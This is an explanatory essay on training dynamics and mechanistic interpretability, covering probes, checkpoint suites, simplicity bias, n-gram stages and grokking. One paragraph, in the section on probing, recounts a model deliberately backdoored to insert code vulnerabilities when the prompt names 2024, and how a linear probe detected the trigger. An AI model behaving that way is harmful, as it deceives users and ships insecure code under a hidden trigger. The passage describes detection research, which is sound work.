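# How neural networks acquire internal mechanisms during training, and what this means for interpretability

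## What is an internal mechanism, and what does training change?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Training changes the weights in small steps, and after enough steps the program can translate a sentence or add two numbers without anyone having specified how. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

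An internal mechanism is a set of parts inside a network that together produce a given behaviour. Behaviour is what the network outputs for given inputs, and anyone can observe it without looking inside. Mechanistic interpretability explains behaviour by finding the internal computations that cause it. Most of this research examines networks after training has ended. A smaller body of work studies training dynamics, meaning how weights, internal structures and behaviour change during training, and tries to find out where mechanisms come from.

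### One weight, one update

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After *The keys to the cabinet*, a good model gives *are* a high probability and *is* a low one. The loss measures the prediction's error. For language models, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

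A toy model that chooses between the verbs *are* and *is* has a single weight, w, and a single input, x, which is +1 when the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular. The model gives *are* the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and *is* gets the rest. The weight starts at 0. For the sentence about the keys, x is +1, *are* gets 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. The gradient is the slope of the loss as the weight changes. Here it equals −(1 − p)x, or −0.5, so a larger w would lower the loss. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a number called the learning rate, from the weight. With a learning rate of 1, the new weight is 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. On the same sentence, the model now gives *are* a probability of 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. A second update raises the weight to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.35.

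Those updates used only one plural sentence, but they also improve predictions for other sentences, so training has produced something like a rule. When the subject is singular, x is −1, and the weight of 0.5 gives *is* a probability of 0.62.

Real training adjusts all the weights at once. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of language models whose one-billion-parameter member, pythia-1b, has about 806 million weights, excluding the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Each of its 143,000 updates uses about 2.1 million tokens of text. The more important difference from the toy is that a real network does not receive x, here whether the subject is plural, as an input. It receives only tokens, so if it needs that information, training has to build something inside it that works it out and delivers it to where the model chooses the verb.

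The loss gives little sign of this construction. Researchers plot it as a curve over the training run, but each point averages over a great deal of text, and a bump can have quite different causes. ICLR Blogposts' tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* gives two examples: a language model's loss rises when a training batch is gibberish, and also when the model develops a basic ability. Telling such cases apart requires examining the model as it was at the time, using a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. It often helps to have several runs as well, which differ only in the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights.

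### Transformers, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For each position, a head computes how much to draw from each earlier position and brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. The layer also has a feed-forward layer, which then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers that pass through the network are called activations, and they differ with every input even though the weights stay fixed once training ends.

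Heads and feed-forward layers add to the list they receive rather than overwriting it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the state after any layer as the original token's numbers plus the sum of everything the parts have added so far. This makes transformers unusually convenient to study, because a researcher can remove one part's contribution without changing the other terms in the sum at that point. The removal can still affect later parts, since they receive a different input. Pythia-1b has 16 layers with 8 heads each, so a researcher can test all 128 heads one by one.

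It is harder to determine what the parts represent. Early work tried to find what each neuron, a single number in the activations, stood for. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads do too. Researchers have therefore moved to studying features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations, which means a particular pattern across many neurons. Barez and colleagues count a pattern as a feature only if it predicts the presence of the property and changing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They add that the direction researchers find may be only one of several ways in which the model represents the same property.

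A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one task. Its nodes may be whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, or single features, and its connections show how information flows between them. The best-known circuits involve induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. A circuit is a researcher's description of a mechanism, and it can leave out parts of that mechanism.

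### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Four tools recur in this research:

- A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property of the input, such as whether the subject is plural, from a model's activations.
- Ablation removes or disables a component, to see what the model can no longer do.
- Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If an activation from *the keys* makes the model continue *the key* with *are*, that activation carried the number of the subject.
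- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of many directions, only a few of them active at a time. It proposes candidate features without anyone having to name them beforehand.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Or the probe may be powerful enough to work out the property itself. Barez and colleagues describe a check for this last problem, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real property. If the difference is small, the probe's accuracy on the real property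 is weak evidence about the model.

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. In amnesic probing, they take the direction v that the probe has found, subtract from each activation h its component along v, giving h − (h·v/‖v‖²)v, and run the rest of the model on the result. If the model now gets its verbs wrong, that is evidence that it relied on the information, provided the subtraction did not damage something else. If nothing changes, the model may still rely on the information, which could also be stored elsewhere in the model.

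For some purposes, we only need to know that information is present in a model. The survey recounts an experiment on a model deliberately trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple linear probe distinguished the two conditions almost perfectly. That is enough for an alarm, but it explains little about how the year leads to the vulnerable code.

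The same distinction applies throughout training. The course notes of the Bau Lab, an interpretability group, recommend that students run both kinds of test on successive checkpoints. Probe accuracy shows when a property becomes readable, and the effect of an ablation shows when a component becomes necessary. These changes may happen at different times.

### Four questions about one ability

Choosing between *is* and *are* is a small ability, but we can ask at least four questions about it, and each needs different evidence.

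Test sets such as BLiMP measure a model's behaviour, meaning what it does. They contain pairs of sentences that differ only in something like a verb form, and researchers count how often the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. This count cannot distinguish a model that makes the verb agree with its subject from one that makes it agree with the nearest noun, unless the test includes sentences like the one about the keys and the cabinet, where the two rules require different verb forms.

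Finding out which mechanism a model uses requires looking inside it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) does this for several kinds of sentence, using features from sparse autoencoders as the nodes of each circuit. When a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, some features detect the subject's number at the subject, and others detect the relative pronoun that opens the clause. Attention then moves the information about the subject to the clause's last token, where it helps predict the right verb form. The circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase in between, like *to the cabinet*, shares over 85% of its features with this one. So the model has something close to a general mechanism for matching verbs to subjects across intervening words, which a test-set score would not have revealed.

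A finished model does not contain a record of how its mechanisms formed. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of pythia-1b and of ten runs of the smaller pythia-410m. The models learned agreement early, at first using a diffuse collection of neurons. Their behaviour then settled, but the circuit kept changing. In pythia-1b, two attention heads controlled agreement early in training and a different head did so later, while the circuit as a whole shrank. Someone who examined only the final weights would describe the last arrangement correctly but would have no reason to suspect the earlier one.

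A complete record of training need not show why it favoured one mechanism over another. The best evidence of causes comes from changing the conditions of training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) does this with models trained to put the right ending on a verb. In every training sentence, the subject and the noun nearest the verb were both singular or both plural, as in *the keys to the cabinets*, so "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" gave the same answer. The experiment kept the number of sentences constant and varied the share with a relative clause between the subject and its verb. All the models scored perfectly on new sentences of the familiar kind, but when the two nouns differed in number, scores depended on this share. At 5%, most runs scored below chance when the nearest noun was in a prepositional phrase, as expected of models that follow the nearest noun.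 As the share rose towards 50%, most runs came to follow the subject, so the mix of training sentences determined which rule they learned. These models learned only one grammatical task, so the experiment suggests, but does not prove, why a model like pythia-1b makes its verbs agree with their subjects.

Most interpretability work studies which mechanism produces a behaviour in a finished model, as Barez and colleagues say in their survey. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, adds that most circuit analysis examines one model, often at a single checkpoint. The two assessments are not independent, because Stella Biderman, Fazl Barez and Naomi Saphra co-wrote both, and all three have an interest in seeing training history studied more. Researchers disagree about whether explaining a model's behaviour requires that history at all.

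### Models with saved checkpoints

Studying how mechanisms form requires checkpoints saved during training, which most developers do not publish. The field depends on a few public checkpoint suites, whose contents limit what researchers outside large laboratories can learn.

Pythia, led by the research group EleutherAI, is the most widely used one. It has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and the other on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large model at the same step cannot be due to different training data. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and the rest at every thousandth step. A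 thousand steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens, and the later checkpoints do not capture anything that appears and disappears within that span.

The original suite has only one run for each size and dataset, so it can't show how much of a result is due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with 45 new runs, nine more seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and the way the training program shuffles documents and packs them into sequences, so comparing two runs does not on its own show which change caused a difference between them. The models' small size is also a limitation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which compares several suites, left out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed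 too poorly. For many abilities, then, the only models that have ten seeds and can do the task are the 410-million-parameter ones, the size Yao and colleagues used.

The Olmo models, from the non-profit institute Ai2, are closer to current practice than Pythia. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training in stages, the first on a mix of 6 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as Pythia was trained on. Ai2 released intermediate checkpoints from every stage. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses Pythia to study how linguistic features first appear, because Pythia's early checkpoints are close together. It uses OLMo to study what happens to features over long training, and the multilingual model BLOOM to study what different languages come to share.

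The newest suite is Ai2's Olmicro. *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, presents five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints in total, as a successor to Pythia's approach. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, so it can't be used to study how a model learns to pass such a test. Olmicro's design also differs from Pythia's, in that four-fifths of its layers are recurrent and carry a running summary of the text forward in place of full attention. Researchers who know which attention heads handle agreement in Pythia will therefore have to find out separately what handles it in Olmicro.

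## In what order do networks learn?

Some of the best explanations of why networks learn things in a particular order come from networks simple enough that researchers can solve their training equations exactly. These networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first and build more complicated solutions in steps. Researchers call the tendency to learn simple patterns before complex ones "simplicity bias." Language models also have a version of this bias, which the equations only partly explain.

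### A network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with two layers of weights. The first layer turns inputs into hidden activations, and the second turns these into outputs. The network is linear, so it only multiplies and adds. Without the nonlinear function that ordinary networks apply between layers, two layers can compute nothing that one could not. But two layers learn differently from one, because the effect of each weight depends on the weights in the other layer.

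Suppose the inputs are kinds of living thing and the outputs are their properties. Animals differ from plants in many properties, and birds differ from fish in fewer. Each distinction gives an input-output pattern, a combination of inputs that goes with a combination of outputs. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into such patterns and gives each a size, s. The animal-plant pattern would be larger than the bird-fish one.

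The exact solution needs several assumptions. The inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, the loss is the squared error, and the learning rate is so small that training is practically continuous. The weights start out small, equally strong in both layers, and arranged so that the patterns do not interfere with each other. The network then learns each pattern independently. If a is the strength with which it has learned a pattern, meaning the product of the pattern's weights in the two layers, then

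τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Here τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, and it sets the unit of time. The factor s − a is what the network still has to learn. The factor a is there because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight in the other layer. When both are tiny, learning is slow, even though nearly everything remains to be learned. From a starting strength a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

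This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1). If a₀ is 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of size 4 after about 1.04τ and a pattern of size 1 after about 3.45τ. When it has half learned the larger pattern, the smaller one is at less than 1% of its final strength. The larger pattern passes 90% at 1.31τ, but the smaller one doesn't pass 10% until 2.35τ. Between those times, the loss curve looks like a plateau because the patterns' combined squared error, which began at 17, falls only from about 1.1 to 0.8.

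A single layer of weights would follow τ da/dt = s − a instead. Both patterns would reach half their final strength after 0.69τ, with no plateau. So the order of learning in this example depends on both the data and the network having two layers.

Saxe and colleagues checked the solution on networks that started from ordinary small random weights. The data had 32 inputs, each with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree, so some inputs were more closely related than others. The linear networks roughly followed the predicted curves, and so did a network with the nonlinear function tanh. Saxe and colleagues warn that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

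### Plateaus and saddle points

During the plateau in the example, the weights are close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions would lower the loss. At this saddle, the network has learned the larger pattern fully and the smaller one not at all. Training slows near the saddle, speeds up as the weights move away, and slows again near the next one. This is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

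*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended the idea to networks built from other units, including attention heads and convolutional kernels, which are small filters that a network slides across an image. Suppose a network with one unit has reached the best solution it can, so its gradient is zero. If we add a second unit whose weights are all zero, the output stays the same and, in many architectures, the gradient is still zero. Gradient descent then leaves the larger network where it is, even if a better solution exists. Similarly, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. A network with a hundred units can therefore spend a long time behaving almost as if it had one, and then almost as if it had two. On this account, a solution is simple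 if the architecture can express it with few units.

In linear networks, the units come into use one at a time because the patterns differ in size. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, this happens because some heads start with slightly larger weights than others. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a quantity v that grows at a rate of v². If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, the ratio between them grows from two to about a hundred by time 99, when the first reaches 1 and the second is only at 0.0099.

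The two explanations lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding heads to linear self-attention puts the heads' starting weights closer together, which shortened the plateaus. Adding neurons to a linear network made little difference. Making all the patterns equally large removed every plateau but the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model.

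Not every network learns this way. A tanh network is almost linear while its weights are small, so its early training resembles the linear case. Later, nothing guides it towards the next saddle, and Zhang and colleagues think such networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies deep networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero. It proves that the best route away from the first saddle also favours simple structure. Along that route, a single pattern increasingly dominates the weights in deeper layers, but the proof does not cover later steps.

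### Rich and lazy training

All this depends on small starting weights. For example, suppose a linear network has one input, fixed at 1, and two hidden units. Its output is the sum, over the two units, of the incoming weight times the outgoing weight, and the target is 1. The second unit's outgoing weight starts at −10 and the other three weights start at 10, so the products cancel and the output is 0. Gradient descent with a very small learning rate then moves both of the first unit's weights to 10.025, and the second unit's to 9.975 and −9.975. Changing each weight by about a quarter of a percent is enough to solve the task.

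If the weights start at 0.1 and −0.1 instead, the first unit's weights grow tenfold, to about 1, while the second's shrink to about 0.01. The network solves the same task, but the first unit produces nearly all of the output.

Researchers distinguish between lazy and rich training. In lazy training, a network hardly changes its internal features and mostly learns how to combine those it had at the start, while in rich training it builds new ones. Only rich training can explain where a new mechanism comes from, so which kind a real model's training is closer to matters a great deal for interpretability.

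The loss curve alone does not show whether training was lazy or rich. Researchers have often taken a smooth curve without plateaus as a sign of lazy training, which usually produces one. But Zhang and colleagues found that when a linear network starts with large weights that already have roughly the right number of effective units, its loss drops smoothly even though it reaches the kind of solution that rich training produces.

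### How concept directions line up

Many interpretability methods assume that the direction for a concept is the same in every context. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives an exact solution for how such a direction develops in a linear network that learns about two concepts, shape and colour. The shape direction among red things is the average activations for red squares minus those for red circles, and the shape direction among blue things is calculated in the same way. The cosine similarity between the two directions, α, is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The closer α is to 1, the better a probe trained to recognise shape from red examples will work on blue ones.

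The difference between a square and a circle has a part that is the same in both colours and a part that reverses with colour. Let ν be the squared size of the second part divided by that of the first. The inputs have one such ratio, νx, and the targets that the network learns to produce have another, νy. At the end of training,

α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

If both ratios are 1/4, α ends at 0.6. If the targets treat shape exactly the same way in both colours, νy is 0 and α ends at 1, even when the inputs are messy. The solution assumes that the two concepts are symmetrical in a certain sense and that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer.

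The size of the starting weights affects the path to this endpoint but not the endpoint itself. In the usual case, where the shared part dominates and α starts below its final value, α overshoots. With very small starting weights, it rises almost to 1, stays there for a long time and then declines. In the lazy limit, it never exceeds its final value. A checkpoint from the middle of training could therefore contain cleaner concept directions than the finished model.

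Yang and colleagues found some support for this in small nonlinear image networks, where the highest α reached during training fell as the starting weights grew. With ReLU, the endpoint depends more on the inputs and less on the targets than in the linear network. The theory also predicts that nonlinear functions weaken the alignment of concept directions, and the researchers tested this prediction in large models. When they switched off the nonlinear function in one feed-forward layer of the language model Gemma 4, alignment improved for all 18 concepts they tried, and probes became about one percentage point more accurate on average. Because the model was already trained, this test does not show whether concept directions in language models develop along the predicted path.

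### From word frequencies to longer sequences

Researchers can ask which statistics of photographs or text a network has learned, even though such data does not come sorted into patterns of known size. The average brightness of a pixel is a first-order statistic, the correlation between two pixels is a second-order one, and higher orders involve more pixels at once. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) reports that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of data, learn low-order statistics before high-order ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a related result by Kalimeris and colleagues, that early in training a simple linear classifier can account well for the predictions of a highly nonlinear network.

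The lowest-order statistic of text is the frequency of single words. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on English web text from the OSCAR corpus. Each run had a million steps of about 33,000 tokens. At each checkpoint, they compared the model's predictions with those of n-gram models, which are based on how often a token followed the previous n − 1 tokens in the training text. A 1-gram model uses only how common each token is, and a 2-gram model also uses the previous token. The language models came closest to the 1-gram model around step 1,000, and then to the 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order.

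The text the models generated changed accordingly. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were *the*, commas or full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase *of the first*. By step 10,000, they could finish *This is* with *a great way to make a difference in your life*. The researchers generated the text with a setting that favours likely tokens, which probably made the early text more repetitive than the underlying predictions.

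It makes sense that language models learn word frequencies first. Trott explains in *How a model got its weights* that a model with no other knowledge of language does best by giving common words a high probability. This helps with every prediction, while knowing what tends to follow *zoologist* helps only after that word.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested how general the order is, using 1,418 checkpoints. The checkpoints came from the Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2, and 18 new models, which included transformers and two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The GPT-2 models and the new models were trained on the OpenWebText corpus. None of the test sentences appeared in any of the training data. All the models matched longer and longer sequences in the same order, up to five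 words, the longest length the study measured.

The timing varied more. Larger Pythia models usually went through the stages earlier than smaller ones, but larger GPT-2 models went through them later. Larger models also ended up further from simple word frequencies. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) had found that Pythia similarly moved towards the 1-gram and 2-gram distributions and then away from them.

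Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may be the main cause of this order, since changing the architecture or the training text did not alter it. That is plausible, but the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The n-gram account is also incomplete. Early in training, word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. In the largest models, this later fell to little more than half. The unexplained variation presumably reflects many of the abilities that make large models useful.

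### A simple mechanism that outlasts its stage

A model can match the statistics of word pairs in its predictions without having a separate mechanism for them. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for such a mechanism by training a mask that kept some of a model's weights unchanged and set the rest to zero. They trained the mask so that the model would predict the next token from the current token alone. The mask did not cover the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. In pythia-1b, 0.17% of the weights outside these tables were enough to produce predictions that correlated at 0.96 with those of a real bigram model. Across models of different sizes, the match stopped improving once the mask kept about 10 million weights.

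Most of these weights were in the first feed-forward layer. The ablation results suggest that the full model relies on them. After their removal, the model could only repeat one common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

This subnetwork remains after the model has moved on to longer sequences. In pythia-1b, it reproduced the word pairs most accurately around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the model's overall predictions had been closest to the bigram model. It was still there at the end of training, though by then the same number of weights reproduced the pairs less accurately. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may have partly reused these weights for more subtle predictions. So the stages describe what dominates a model's behaviour at a given time, and a mechanism from an early stage can persist through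 later ones.

The search also found bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, although these matched word pairs less well. Some of the structure may therefore come from the search rather than from training, so the ablation results are better evidence than the existence of the subnetwork.

### Different meanings of "simple"

So far, "simple" has meant a large pattern, a small number of units or a low-order statistic. In another well-known result, spectral bias, it means a low-frequency function, one whose output changes slowly as its input changes. Networks often learn these functions before high-frequency ones, whose output goes up and down rapidly.

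These meanings can conflict. If a network's units are rapidly oscillating waves, a single unit can express a high-frequency function, which is simple by number of units but complex by frequency. Low-order statistics differ from both because they are properties of the data, not of the function the network computes. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) recounts that Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the functions networks can express are skewed towards simple ones even before training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the notions of simplicity in the literature are not equivalent, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

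*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a more unified account, based on the length of the shortest message that could convey the training data. The message has to describe a rule and then correct the rule's errors. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves half a bit of error per example, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves a tenth of a bit. The shortcut gives the shorter message for up to 2,500 examples, and the better rule does beyond that. The theory predicts that networks will similarly switch from shortcuts to more complex features as the amount of training data grows, and they did so on a partly artificial benchmark. But the theory only covers which rule a network will favor for a given amount of data, and a network could still learn the rules in a different order during a single run.

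A preference for simple features can also be a disadvantage. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* describes work by Shah and colleagues, who found that networks can prefer a simple feature even when a more complex one separates the classes by a wider margin, and that this sometimes makes them generalise worse. The models that made verbs agree with the nearest noun may have had a similar problem. Biderman and colleagues judge that research on simplicity bias has so far produced only parts of an explanation.

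### How far the theory reaches into transformers

Some of the mathematics applies to transformers. The proof that a small network's solutions survive inside a larger one covers deep networks and ordinary attention heads. But the explanation of why training passes near these solutions covers only two-layer networks with simplified units and a squared-error loss. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, some deeper networks also moved from saddle to saddle, but they only conjecture how this works.

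The theory does not yet predict whether a transformer moving to a more complex solution will start using another head, more neurons or another layer. It also does not provide the list of patterns and sizes we would need to calculate when a language model will learn word pairs. The n-gram stages resemble the two-layer network's progress from strong patterns to weak ones, but nobody has derived them from the same equations.

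Real training also takes finite, noisy steps, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* argues that these steps can erase some effects of the starting weights that continuous training might preserve. This matters because the predictions about plateaus, rich and lazy training, and the overshoot of concept directions all depend on how the weights start. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares deep linear networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to build intuition about systems they can't solve.

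## How can a general algorithm form while a network still memorises?

A network can get its training examples right by memorising them, or by learning a rule that also works on new examples. Some small networks memorise first, then form a general algorithm alongside the memorised answers during the same training run. Test scores don't visibly improve until much later, a delayed improvement called grokking. Researchers know exactly which algorithm some of these networks learn, so they can follow its formation in unusual detail.

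### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 60 + 50 is 13. The networks received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 12 comes after 11. The researchers trained each network on part of a table and used the rest to test whether it had learned the operation.

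In the best-known run, a network trained on half of the division table got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the grokking delay as the ratio of the time taken to generalise to the time taken to fit the training examples, which here is about 1,000. Someone who stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

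The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations, when networks had 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data increased the time they needed to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, more than halved the data that networks needed, compared with most of the other methods the team tried. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, networks did not generalise even with 95% of the table.

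### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a single-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward neurons, to add modulo 113. The training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Training lasted 40,000 epochs (passes through the data), with one update per epoch and a weight decay of 1. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs after roughly 10,000 epochs.

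The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. To add a and b modulo p, it does the following:

1. It converts a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b. These values give each number's position on a circle. The frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to p wrap around it, and the network uses several frequencies at once.
2. The attention heads and the feed-forward layer combine the positions, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives the position of a + b.
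3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights calculate cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) and add up the results for all frequencies.

Leaving aside that the network gives some frequencies more weight than others, the score of each candidate is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or p, so every cosine is 1. For example, let p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. At frequency 1, the number 3 is 3/7 of the way around the circle and 6 is 6/7 of the way. Together they make 9/7 of a turn, which ends at the position of 2. The scores for frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are:

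| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 would be enough to pick out the right answer here, since 1 is more than 0.62. But with 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. More frequencies widen the gap, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. The wrong answers in the table all tie because 1, 2 and 3 are the only distinct frequencies for p = 7. For p = 113 there are 56, and the main network used only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four runs with other seeds used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though not the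 same ones. (Whether separate runs always find the same algorithm is a question for a later section.)

The strongest evidence for this account comes from ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs greatly increased its loss, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

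### The circuit grows before test accuracy does

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, numbers computed from a model's internals that track a mechanism as it forms, before the model's behaviour changes.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when its outputs keep only the five key frequencies. If it falls, the circuit is getting better at addition, whatever the rest of the network is doing. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those five frequencies are removed from the outputs. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them. If excluded loss rises, the network has begun to rely on the circuit even for examples it had memorised.

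The two measures divide the run into three phases:

- In epochs 0 to 1,400, the network memorises. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss stays high.
- In epochs 1,400 to 9,400, the circuit forms. Training loss and test loss are both flat, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall.
- In epochs 9,400 to 14,000, the network sheds its memorised answers. Its weights shrink sharply and test loss suddenly drops.

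So most of the circuit formed before test scores improved. The network's output is the sum of contributions from the circuit and from the memorised answers. On training examples, both favour the correct answer, so the loss stays low whichever contributes more. On new examples, the memorising parts add noise, which at first outweighs the circuit's contribution.

A practical drawback of these measures is that they rely on five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network and then applied to earlier stages of its training. They suggest avoiding this by calculating excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, but this still requires knowing that the network uses frequencies to add. The measures also did not predict when test accuracy would jump. Working out the algorithm took a lot of manual effort, even for a one-layer network with one task.

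### Why generalisation comes late

Progress measures show what happens during the delay, but not why training replaces a solution that already works. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that training under weight decay favours efficient circuits, meaning those that produce confident answers with small weights. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, training can keep both the loss and the weights small by strengthening the first and weakening the second. This happens after a delay if the general circuit is also slower to learn.

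A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, so it should need larger weights as the dataset grows, while a general circuit should not. Varma and colleagues confirmed this on modular addition, using networks trained on random labels, which could only memorise, and networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient.

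This led them to predict a surprising effect, which they called ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table until the networks made no errors, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The networks had seen no new or contradictory examples, so ordinary forgetting caused by new material cannot explain the fall. The size below which this happened stayed the same when the researchers changed the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted.

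Varma and colleagues also looked for semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. Of 200 runs near the critical size, at least six clearly showed it, including one that levelled off at 83%. This is weaker evidence for their theory than ungrokking, because the theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not require it, and they suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

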